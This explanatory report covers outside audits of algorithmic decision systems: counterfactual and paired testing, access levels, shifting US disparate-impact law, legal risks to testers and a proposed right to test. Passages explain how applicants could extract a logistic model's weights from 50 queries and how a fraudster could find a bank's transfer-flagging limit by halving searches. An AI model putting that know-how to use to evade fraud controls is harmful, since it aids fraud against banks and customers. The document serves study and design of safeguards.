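# External auditing of algorithmic systems: direct testing and access through intermediaries

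## What outsiders can test and what the law lets them do

An outside audit of an algorithmic system is a check by someone who neither built the system nor runs it. Banks, employers, landlords, tax offices and social media companies use software to make or prepare many of their decisions about people, who seldom learn the reasons for them. Journalists, academics, civil rights groups and regulators have developed several ways to audit this software. Some require the company's cooperation, but for the simplest, the tester only has to fill out an application form.

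Suppose an auditor fills in an online loan application for a woman who earns $58,000, has a car loan and made two late payments last year. The lender's program declines her. The auditor then resubmits the application, changing only the applicant's sex, and the program approves it. The applicant's sex therefore changed the decision. This is a counterfactual test, which compares a system's outputs for two inputs that differ only in the feature under suspicion. With a job application, the auditor might change the first name on the résumé or the year of graduation. A counterfactual test done in the field, with two matched applicants or applications, is called a paired test. Civil rights groups ran paired tests on human landlords and employers long before software began making some of their decisions.

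### Why software is easier to test than people

A recruiter who answers only one of two equally good applications may be prejudiced, or may have filled the vacancy in between. One pair cannot separate the two explanations, so researchers send out many applications and compare rates. If employers call back 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 8% of applicants with another, the number of applications a researcher needs in each group is roughly

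n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the study's "power"). Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps require much larger samples. Distinguishing a 10% callback rate from a 5% rate takes about 430 applications per group, but distinguishing 10% from 9% takes about 13,500. Sending both applications to the same employer can lower these figures somewhat, because the employer's selectiveness then affects both applications.

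A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. If an auditor changes one detail of an input and the output changes, that single pair shows that the program is sensitive to the detail. Tests of employers need many pairs, because a reply can also depend on someone's mood or on whether the vacancy has been filled. Not all software is deterministic, however. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, websites run experiments on their visitors, and a company may update its model between two queries. An auditor who suspects any of this has to submit each input several times and analyze the results statistically. Even so, a few thousand queries may take an afternoon, while a few thousand job applications take months, unless the company limits the number of inputs a tester may submit (the query budget).

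One pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex can show that an effect exists, but gives little indication of how common it is. For example, a lender's program might approve every score of 620 or more but secretly take five points off women's scores. Only women who would otherwise have scored between 620 and 624 would lose their loan. An auditor who tested a very strong applicant as a man and as a woman would get two approvals and miss the penalty, unless the program displayed the scores. To estimate how many real applicants the penalty hurts, the auditor has to draw a realistic sample of applicants, change the sex of each, and count the decisions that flip. If none of 300 randomly drawn pairs flips, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions would flip among real applicants, provided the invented applicants resemble them.

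Comparing a pair of applications also doesn't show whether a difference in the result is justified. Cutting the applicant's salary to $30,000 would change the result too, and nobody would object. Changing one detail may also change more than one signal. A first name can signal social class as well as race, so when two names get different results, the test doesn't show which of these the system or the recruiter responded to.

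Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, connect these statistical choices to legal ones by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, for example that the company complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The threshold the auditor picks determines how often an innocent company fails the audit and how often a guilty one passes. False accusations increase with the number of audits, so an auditor who runs one test at the 5% level on each of a hundred innocent companies should expect to accuse about five of them.

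### Levels of access

Everything described so far requires only black-box access, the ability to see a system's inputs and outputs but nothing inside it. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least this access. Their main reason is that when an auditor chooses the query and observes the response, the result can be attributed to the system itself, whereas other kinds of access yield less conclusive findings. Black-box testing also leaves the company's code and data where they are, keeps working after the company redesigns its model, and can be done before release, on cases that have not yet come up.

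Access to internals includes the code, the list of input variables and the model's learned parameters. With it, an auditor can check whether sex is an input and trace a penalty to its source, whereas an outsider could find the penalty only by guessing the right pair of test inputs. Cen and Alur use the term "gray-box access" for partial access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers.

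Training data, logs of past decisions, validation studies and internal emails show an auditor how real applicants fared and what the developers knew. Test queries cannot replace these records, however many are run. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. They still consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work across many products cannot be tailored to each one. That seems right for routine compliance checks but less convincing for a dispute about a single system, where the audit needs to be tailored to that system.

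How much access an auditor gets also depends on who hired the auditor. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires under a contract that sets the scope of the audit, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who work without such a contract. A contract can give an auditor access to the company's files, but it can also exclude questions that would be awkward for the company. A journalist is free to investigate any question but often has access only to the public website.

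### Evasion and audit manipulation

Audits must be designed around two dangers that call for opposite choices. The first is evasion, in which people judged by the system use knowledge of it to escape a correct decision. For example, a fraudster who learns that transfers under a certain amount never trigger a review may keep transfers below that amount. Changing one's behavior in response to a rule is not always evasion. A borrower who learns that late payments count and starts paying on time has become a better risk. Some knowledge is also hard to exploit. A woman who learns that a lender penalizes women can complain, but that knowledge would do little to help a bad borrower get a loan.

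The other danger is audit manipulation, in which the company gives auditors different answers from those it gives real users. A lender that recognizes an auditor's test applications by their source or unnatural neatness could send them to a fairer model and keep using the old one for its customers. Passing the audit would then not show that the lender treats its customers lawfully. Detecting the switch is a separate technical problem.

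An audit can reveal information that helps fraudsters evade a system, and a company that recognizes its auditors can treat them differently from ordinary customers. The obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse. The usual proposal for preventing evasion is intermediated access, in which a trusted third party examines the system and reports its findings but not the details. The company then knows who is auditing it and when. Anonymous testers who look like ordinary customers are much harder to single out, but fraudsters could also test the system anonymously to learn how to evade it. The sensible form of audit depends on which danger is greater for the system being audited.

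### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and a counterfactual test is more relevant to one than to the other. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance.

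The counterfactual test fits disparate treatment closely. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids adverse decisions "because of" a protected trait. Lawyers commonly read this as a but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the trait had been different. An auditor can test this directly for a given application by comparing two versions that differ only in the trait. The comparison does not establish that anyone at the company intended the result, so a plaintiff who has to prove intent must combine it with documents and testimony.

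The test can miss disparate impact altogether. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose default model contains no race variable but learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain census tracts, default more often. Those variables predict default partly because they carry information about race. The application form has no field for race, so an auditor cannot vary it. Changing the census tract can show that the tract affects the decision, but to determine whether this harms one group more than another, the auditor needs population data on who lives where and who applies.

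A proven gap is not enough to win a case. Under Title VII, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt. For software, this last step means finding a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Building and comparing such models normally requires the company's own data, so an outsider with only black-box access usually cannot complete this step.

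### Where federal agencies stand in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also directed them to reconsider pending cases and settlements based on disparate impact and to explore overriding state protections, as Banks and colleagues recount. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped disparate impact as a theory of liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Agencies had already removed guidance on algorithms, including a 2023 EEOC document on hiring software and a 2024 housing document on screening rental applicants,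 according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*.

How much of the disparate impact doctrine an agency can undo by itself depends on the doctrine's legal source in each field. The doctrine is weakest under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, because it existed there only in agency regulations, which only agencies could enforce after a 2001 Supreme Court decision. The Justice Department repealed its version in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced its own repeal in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department took the same step in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also repealed its version in a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s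 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can repeal it, but the Justice Department has reinterpreted it. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for such effects will protect itself by making decisions with race in mind, which is itself discrimination. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII by doing so.

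The office considers disparate impact legitimate only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. In its view, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job related unless someone proves otherwise. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative.

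Under this reading, a model that predicts performance or default even moderately well would nearly always survive a legal challenge, because it serves a business purpose almost by definition. Banks and colleagues disagree, arguing that AI systems produce racial disparities without intent or racial categories, so disparate impact is the main doctrine for challenging them. They also worry about companies that want to fix the problem voluntarily, because choosing among models to shrink a racial gap involves attention to race, which the Supreme Court has treated with growing suspicion in recent decisions.

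The June opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas welcomed the opinion as clarifying constitutional limits, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). But Bloomberg Government noted that it makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias.

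The law has changed most in credit. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the regulation's "effects test" and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion about the act on June 12. The rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged it in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit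 Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The law on housing is less settled. The federal regulation, which HUD (2026) traces to a rule of February 2013, recognizes disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and sets out who bears the burden of proof. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove the regulation and leave the question to the courts. A supplemental notice with a publication date of August 10 (Federal Register, 2026) extended the proposal to HUD's Title VI rules. Removing the Fair Housing Act regulation would not end private suits, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself permits disparate-impact claims.

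Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on September 17, 2026, that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An outside auditor who finds a disparate impact can now take it to fewer federal officials, but can still take it to courts and some states. Evidence of disparate treatment has kept its legal force everywhere, so the counterfactual test is relatively more valuable than it was two years ago.

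### The legal risks of invented applicants

In most counterfactual tests the auditor invents a person, but the terms of service of hiring, rental and social media sites commonly forbid false profiles, multiple accounts and automated data collection. For years researchers feared that breaking those terms was a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and some prosecutors and courts had treated a website's terms as defining what its owner authorized.

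*Sandvig v. Barr* addressed whether researchers who violate a website's terms of service commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites to test whether the ranking algorithms discriminated. In 2016, before anyone had prosecuted them, they and other plaintiffs sued the government with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service does not, by itself, violate the act. He reasoned that a contrary ruling would let website owners decide what counts as a crime. Because the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot. His ruling does not bind other courts.

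The Supreme Court took a similar direction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his valid login to search a license plate database in exchange for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held 6–3 that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The majority noted that the government's broader reading would make it a crime to embellish a dating profile. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords make an area off-limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. The risk of prosecution is now low for an auditor who fills in a public form, but higher for one who gets around a login or a block. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for, among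 other things, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, though a later administration can withdraw it.

Neither case removed the risk of civil liability, because terms of service can still be an enforceable contract. In 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ Labs, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and through its contractors' use of fake profiles. A court might be more lenient with a university, since hiQ had commercial aims. But a company can also easily end a test by closing the auditor's accounts.

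Testing lenders carries an additional risk because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's decision on a loan. Testers have therefore generally asked lenders about products and terms without formally applying. Applying as an invented borrower, like the one at the start of this section, would be legally risky unless the lender agreed to the test. Housing testers face less legal risk because courts have accepted their method and, in some circumstances, let them sue.

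Recent proposals to protect researchers rely mostly on companies' consent. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers of general-purpose AI to set up programs for reporting flaws and to promise not to sue outsiders who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, a protection known as a legal safe harbor. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects organizations with freelance security researchers, published a similar safe-harbor statement for AI testing. Both protect testers only if the company has signed up, and a company with a discriminatory model has little reason to do so.

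## A proposed right to test decisions, and where it would apply

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right to test that would not require the company's consent. Anyone who loses a job, a loan or an apartment partly because of an algorithm could test the system that rejected them.

Stewart, an independent researcher, distinguishes understanding a decision from being able to challenge it. US law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons, such as a "high debt-to-income ratio". But an applicant still can't check whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or find out whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the result. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such evidence, as it did in the tenant-screening case *Louis v. SafeRent*, but only after someone has found a lawyer and gone to court. Stewart wants people to be able to collect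 the evidence before they take those steps.

He calls the mechanism "counterfactual interrogation", a counterfactual test in which the person who received the decision chooses what to vary. A company that tells an applicant she would have qualified with another $5,000 of income also makes a counterfactual comparison, but in that case the company chooses which feature to vary.

### From rejection to appeal

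The right would apply when an algorithm played a material part in an adverse decision. The applicant would then have 30 days to request access to a test interface, where she could submit altered versions of her own application. The company would have to test them on the version of the model used in the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the applicant's favor, much as courts can presume that destroyed evidence was unfavorable to the party that destroyed it.

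The applicant may submit up to 50 queries. For each one, the interface returns a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no code, training data or information about other people. Because most applicants wouldn't know what to vary, regulators would specify a default set of changes for each field, such as different names or date formats. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 queries would cover race, sex, age and disability. The applicant could use the rest to test her own suspicions, for example about a gap year.

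Any of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

- A change flips the outcome, from rejection to acceptance or the reverse.
- A change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- A change moves her rank by more than 5 points, if she was within 10 points of the cutoff.
- At least three changes affect the score in a way that fits a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with older people.

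The company would then have to justify its system's response to the change, and an independent adjudicator would decide whether the justification is good enough. The company would have to justify the response even if a human made the final decision. Stewart reasons that either the score influenced that person, or the company should explain why it uses the score at all. He would also penalize companies that run a fairer model in the test interface than in real use.

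His worked example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. An AI hiring screen gives her 0.42, below the 0.60 she needed. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Changing "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" raises the original score to 0.58. Replacing "25 years enterprise" with "extensive full-stack" gives 0.64, and replacing two older technologies, J2EE and SOAP, with the newer Spring Boot and REST gives 0.69. If the employer can only answer that the model learned from historical data and that nobody knows why it scores this way, Maria wins her appeal.

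A well-advised employer could raise further objections. The new name changes both Maria's apparent sex and her apparent ethnicity, so the test can't separate their effects. Spring Boot and REST are different skills from J2EE and SOAP, and an employer who needs Spring Boot and REST has a good reason to score them higher. Even changing the graduation year, which gave Maria her best evidence, produces an odd applicant who finished college in 2011 and has 25 years of experience. Stewart accepts that the dispute is often about whether two inputs are equivalent, and leaves that question to the adjudicator.

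### False alarms

Scores also move for no good reason. From informal testing, Stewart reports that rewording an input without changing its meaning typically shifts the score by 2 to 5 percentile points. He set the 15-point threshold to stay above this noise, and for a single comparison it does. If the noise in a score difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a harmless change exceeds 15 points only 0.27% of the time. But an applicant with 50 queries has 50 chances:

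1 − (1 − 0.0027)^50 ≈ 0.13

About 13% of people who use all their queries would therefore find at least one apparent violation in an unbiased system. This calculation treats the 50 comparisons as independent, but they share the same original score, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Someone who makes only 15 changes has about a 4% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a company rejects 10,000 people and 4% of them ask to test the system. By Stewart's figures, that is roughly the rate at which Americans with credit records file disputes. If all 400 use their full budget, about 50 of them (13%) will have grounds for an appeal because of noise alone. That seems tolerable, since an appeal only obliges the company to explain itself. Raising the threshold to about 16.4 points would cut the 13% to 5%.

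The 5-point rule for applicants near the cutoff produces far more false alarms. With the same noise, about one harmless change in three shifts the score by more than 5 points, and 98% of applicants who make ten such changes would trigger the rule at least once. Even if the standard deviation were only 2 points, 46% of those who used all 50 queries would trigger it. The pattern rule is also prone to false alarms because it sets no minimum size for the effects, and three random shifts all go in the suspected direction one time in eight.

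Repeating a query doesn't reduce this noise if the system is deterministic. The applicant would have to try several wordings of the same change and average the results, which uses up the budget.

Stewart's other estimates imply many more appeals. He expects about 8% of changes to exceed even a 20-point threshold. At that rate, more than half of applicants who made ten changes would have grounds to appeal, though some of them would have found a real fault.

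### The study of 168 legal cases

To show that evidence matters more than explanations, Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. They cover employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms, and 36 come from outside the United States. He recorded whether the challengers obtained evidence about how the system behaved and whether they succeeded. He counted court victories, regulatory findings and settlements of at least $50,000 as successes.

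In the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, or 93%, while those without it won 1 of 11. That one win concerned a fraud-detection system at California's unemployment agency, which had locked out large numbers of claimants until public and legislative pressure forced a reversal. Explanations made little difference, as all four challengers who had received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

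One of the losses was *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis could not examine how the program weighed its inputs.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the victories. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Judges may also grant access more readily to plaintiffs who already have a strong case. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalizes applicants over 50, and no access if their claim stayed general. This made a well-developed case more likely to count as one with access. Some of the losses without access also had little to do with evidence, including three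 suits by Uber and Lyft drivers that failed because of arbitration agreements.

He coded all the cases alone. Two weeks later he recoded 50 of them and reached the same judgment about access in 47. That shows he was consistent, but it can't reveal a bias he had both times.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The main table has 120 resolved cases, but the table on explanations has 121 and counts 12 losses without access instead of 10. One robustness check leaves out the six platform cases, all of which he coded as having full access, yet the number of cases *without* access rises from 11 to 13. The text describes disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, while the case list codes all three as having none. A direct count of the case list gives 94 wins out of 101 with access and 1 out of 14 without. Cases with access still succeed far more often despite these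 errors, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Why the platform cases failed

Stewart cites the six platform cases as evidence that access is necessary but not sufficient. He says the plaintiffs had examined the algorithms in full but lost because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

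In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended Hamas content to people likely to sympathize with it. The appeals court held that deciding what to show to whom is part of publishing, so Section 230 protected the company. Matthew Herrick lost his suit against the dating app Grindr, where an ex-boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. Courts also applied Section 230 in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a suit over the death of a man from drugs he had arranged to buy through a website, and in *M.P. v. Meta*, a suit by the daughter of a victim of the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

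The Supreme Court decided the other two cases without ruling on Section 230 immunity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the platforms knowingly helped the Islamic State carry out an attack. It then sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back to the lower court.

Courts dismissed all six suits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true and ask whether the law would offer a remedy. Nobody had examined the algorithms from the inside, so "full access" is the wrong label, and the cases can't show how plaintiffs with full evidence would fare. Stewart describes two gates, with evidence first and legal doctrine second, but these suits failed on the law before the plaintiffs could reach the evidence.

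The proposed right is for people contesting a decision about their own post or account, which none of the six plaintiffs was doing. But courts have often applied Section 230 to those disputes as well. A user who proved that a moderation system penalizes a dialect could take the result to the platform or a regulator, but would probably still lose in a US court.

### Which systems people could test themselves

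Stewart would let people directly test systems used in employment, credit, housing, education and health coverage. He proposes access through intermediaries for systems used in fraud detection, abuse prevention, national security and criminal investigation. He bases the division on motive. Job applicants have a "defensive" motive because they want fair treatment for their actual qualifications, while fraudsters have an "offensive" one because they want to escape detection.

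Content moderation falls into both groups. One passage lists it among the fields suited to direct access. Another puts it in a middle tier, where users would get limited access or go through a representative, and under a third, users would wait 48 to 72 hours to contest real-time moderation. The inconsistency reflects a real difficulty, because the same system screens posts from people whose posts it has wrongly removed and from spammers who would keep rewording their posts until one got through.

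For fraud detection, Stewart proposes licensed representatives. A customer whose bank has frozen her account would turn to a specialist, who would inspect the system's internals and summarize what matters for her appeal. Representatives would owe confidentiality, as lawyers do, and could lose their license for leaking details. They could examine an individual case thoroughly, but the profession doesn't exist yet, and fraudsters could hire representatives too.

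To prevent abuse, government agencies would test systems periodically and publish overall results. Affected people would not have to do anything, but they would depend on an agency being willing to test. He bases this partly on the CFPB's fair-lending examinations, but the CFPB no longer recognizes disparate impact in lending.

National security systems would use escrow, in which a neutral party, such as a judge reviewing the material in private, verifies how the system behaves without disclosing operational details. Inspectors general would test systems used in criminal investigations, and defendants could still demand evidence in court.

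Companies could also publish their error rates by demographic group. A woman could then learn that a system often makes mistakes about people like her, but not whether it made one about her.

The last design delays review. Banks would open fraud alerts to review after clearing them, and platforms would open moderation decisions after 48 hours. Delay works only when the secret information soon stops being useful. The location of a police checkpoint is useless the next day, but a rule that flags transfers above a certain amount is just as useful to a fraudster a week later, unless the bank has changed it.

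### When knowledge helps people evade a system

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing one's behavior to improve an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality being estimated. For example, a man whose insurer tracks his exercise would be gaming the algorithm if he strapped the tracker to his dog, but not if he took up running.

They distinguish four ways of gaming. US police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on highways listed a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and air fresheners as signs to look for. Traffickers who learn this can avoid the patrolled roads (avoidance) or tidy the car and add keys to the ring (altered conduct). They can also send out decoys who fit the profile but carry no drugs (obfuscation). The fourth way is to falsify the data (altered input), for example by lying on a form.

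Bambauer and Zarsky also find gaming among respectable people. Students take test-preparation courses that teach little beyond the test, and future home buyers use credit cards just to build a record. Much of this gaming happens in the fields that Stewart considers defensive. An engineer who has never used Spring Boot could put it on her next résumé after seeing Maria's results. An honest customer with a frozen account, on the other hand, has as defensive a motive as any job applicant. Every system judges people with a mix of motives, so motive is a poor way to sort systems.

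*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, by Cofone and Strandburg, argues that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only when four conditions hold. The system must rely on weak proxies, which are features only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure must concern features that people can change, and changing them must be worthwhile. The change must also leave the person no more deserving than before. Suppose a store prefers tall applicants for stocking shelves. Telling a short applicant about this doesn't help her game the system, because she can't make herself taller, but it lets her argue that short workers are better at filling the lower shelves.

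Mortgage lending mostly fails to meet these conditions. It relies on income, employment and savings, which are hard to change and which a lender can verify, so direct testing looks fairly safe. Stewart puts hiring screens in the same group as mortgage lending, but a screen that rewards particular words on a résumé can meet all four conditions. Fraud rules about the size and timing of payments usually meet them too. Stewart is right to restrict access to those rules, but because payment size and timing are easy to change, rather than because of the motives of the person asking.

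Cofone and Strandburg point out that avoidance is mainly a problem in law enforcement, because people who apply for a job or a loan want the system to consider them. But even in policing, secrecy has limits. US police have to document and explain their grounds for every arrest and most stops, as Bambauer and Zarsky note, although criminals can learn from the explanations.

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-serving behavior by decision-makers. It proposes tying disclosure duties to the quality of the decisions, judged partly by the types of errors and by how outcomes differ between groups.

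A company that relies on weak proxies may face a real threat of gaming and also have a bad system to hide. Cofone and Strandburg suggest improving the proxy. If a software company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, anyone can pass by buying one. A weak applicant would have to study or forge a transcript if the company instead used grades in software engineering courses.

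### What 50 queries reveal

Cofone and Strandburg consider it much safer to list the features a system uses than to reveal how much weight each one has. Stewart's interface would give applicants scores from which they might work out the weights. He replies that 50 queries can cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a system with 10 to 50 features. That is true, but an applicant who can work out the formula doesn't need to try every input.

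Consider logistic regression, a simple and widely used kind of model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The conversion is easy to reverse:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The applicant knows the inputs (x) and the score, so each query gives her one linear equation. She can find the d weights (w) and the constant (b) with d + 1 suitably chosen queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with models they had trained on synthetic and public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. With 50 queries, an applicant could recover a logistic model with up to 49 inputs, which covers nearly the whole range that Stewart calls typical.

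If Maria's hiring screen were a logistic model that treated the graduation year as a number, she could calculate the year's weight from two of her scores. On the scale of the equation above, 0.42 becomes −0.32 and 0.71 becomes 0.90, so twenty years added 1.22, or 0.061 per year. The cutoff of 0.60 becomes 0.41, so she could also calculate that a graduation year of 2003 would have been just enough to pass.

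Many real systems would be harder to copy. An applicant who uploads a résumé has to guess how the software turns it into numbers, and one question about occupation can become dozens of inputs. Other kinds of models also take more queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,150 for a decision tree trained on German credit data, and more than 5,000 on average for small neural networks.

But people can pool their queries, and 23 rejected applicants with 50 each would have enough for the decision tree. Stewart would look for coordinated patterns and limit each person to 10 queries a month across all applications. That limit conflicts with the rest of his design, because an applicant would need five months to use her 50 queries and might not finish the default set in the first month.

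Evading a system is also easier than copying it. A fraudster only needs one transfer that gets through. If a bank flags every transfer above some limit below $10,000, he can find the limit to within $10 in ten queries by halving the range each time. A cap of 50 queries would not protect the bank, so fraud detection needs a different safeguard.

Returning less information would make models harder to copy. When Tramèr and colleagues received only the predicted category, they needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a simple two-category model, 50 times as many as when they also received scores. Rounding the scores to two or three decimal places made copies of models with several categories worse, but still much better than copies made without scores.

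An interface could therefore show Maria only whether a change had crossed one of the appeal thresholds. She would still have grounds for an appeal, and the model would be much harder to copy. But she could no longer distinguish a large effect from noise that had barely crossed a threshold.

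## Rental housing: paired testers and tenant-screening software

Paired tests of landlords work almost unchanged on the chatbots that landlords now use, but not on tenant-screening scores, because landlords order the scores after a renter applies and testers have always stopped before applying.

### How a paired test works

A test coordinator picks an advertised apartment and two testers of the same sex and about the same age, one white and one Black. She gives them invented jobs, incomes and households, so both could comfortably afford the rent. If she is gathering evidence for a lawsuit, she often makes the Black tester slightly better off, so the landlord can't cite money as the reason for treating the testers differently. The testers have practiced asking the same neutral questions. They visit a few hours apart, ask what is available and try to see it.

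Each tester then writes a report on which apartments the agent mentioned and showed, what rent and deposit the agent quoted, and whether the agent offered to follow up. They don't discuss the visits, because a tester who hears that her partner got a warm welcome may remember her own as colder. The coordinator compares the two reports.

A coordinator preparing a lawsuit can send a second white tester after the Black one, in case the agent rented out an apartment between the first two visits. Researchers instead randomize who goes first and run many pairs. Suppose the white tester hears about more apartments in 30% of pairs and the Black tester does in 20%. The 30% figure overstates discrimination because some of those differences are due to chance. Researchers therefore usually also report the net figure, which is the difference of 10 percentage points. The net figure can understate discrimination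 if some agents steer Black renters toward particular buildings by offering them more apartments there.

The last large national study of racial discrimination in housing dates from 2012, when the Urban Institute ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Agents were generally as willing to meet with minority testers and tell them about at least one home as they were with white testers. But they told Black testers about 11.4% fewer apartments than their white partners and showed them 4.2% fewer. The gaps were 12.5% and 7.5% for Hispanic testers, and 9.8% and 6.6% for Asian testers. Few real applicants would have noticed, because they couldn't see what agents offered other people.

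These figures are old, and they cover only the first conversation. A tester who applied would have to sign a form full of false statements and consent to a credit check on someone who doesn't exist.

### Federal money for testing

The Justice Department has run its own testing program since 1992 (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2026), but private nonprofits processed 74% of the housing complaints reported in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's annual survey, *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (Akinwumi, 2025). Many of these nonprofits pay for testing with grants from HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program, which Congress created in 1987.

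In February 2025, HUD canceled 78 of these grants, worth $30 million. Four groups sued, and a judge ordered HUD to restore the money. He withdrew the order after a Supreme Court decision in another case cast doubt on his jurisdiction, but HUD kept paying. That July, a second judge ordered HUD to proceed with awarding the money for fiscal 2024. Akinwumi reports that some groups closed or cut staff during the disruption.

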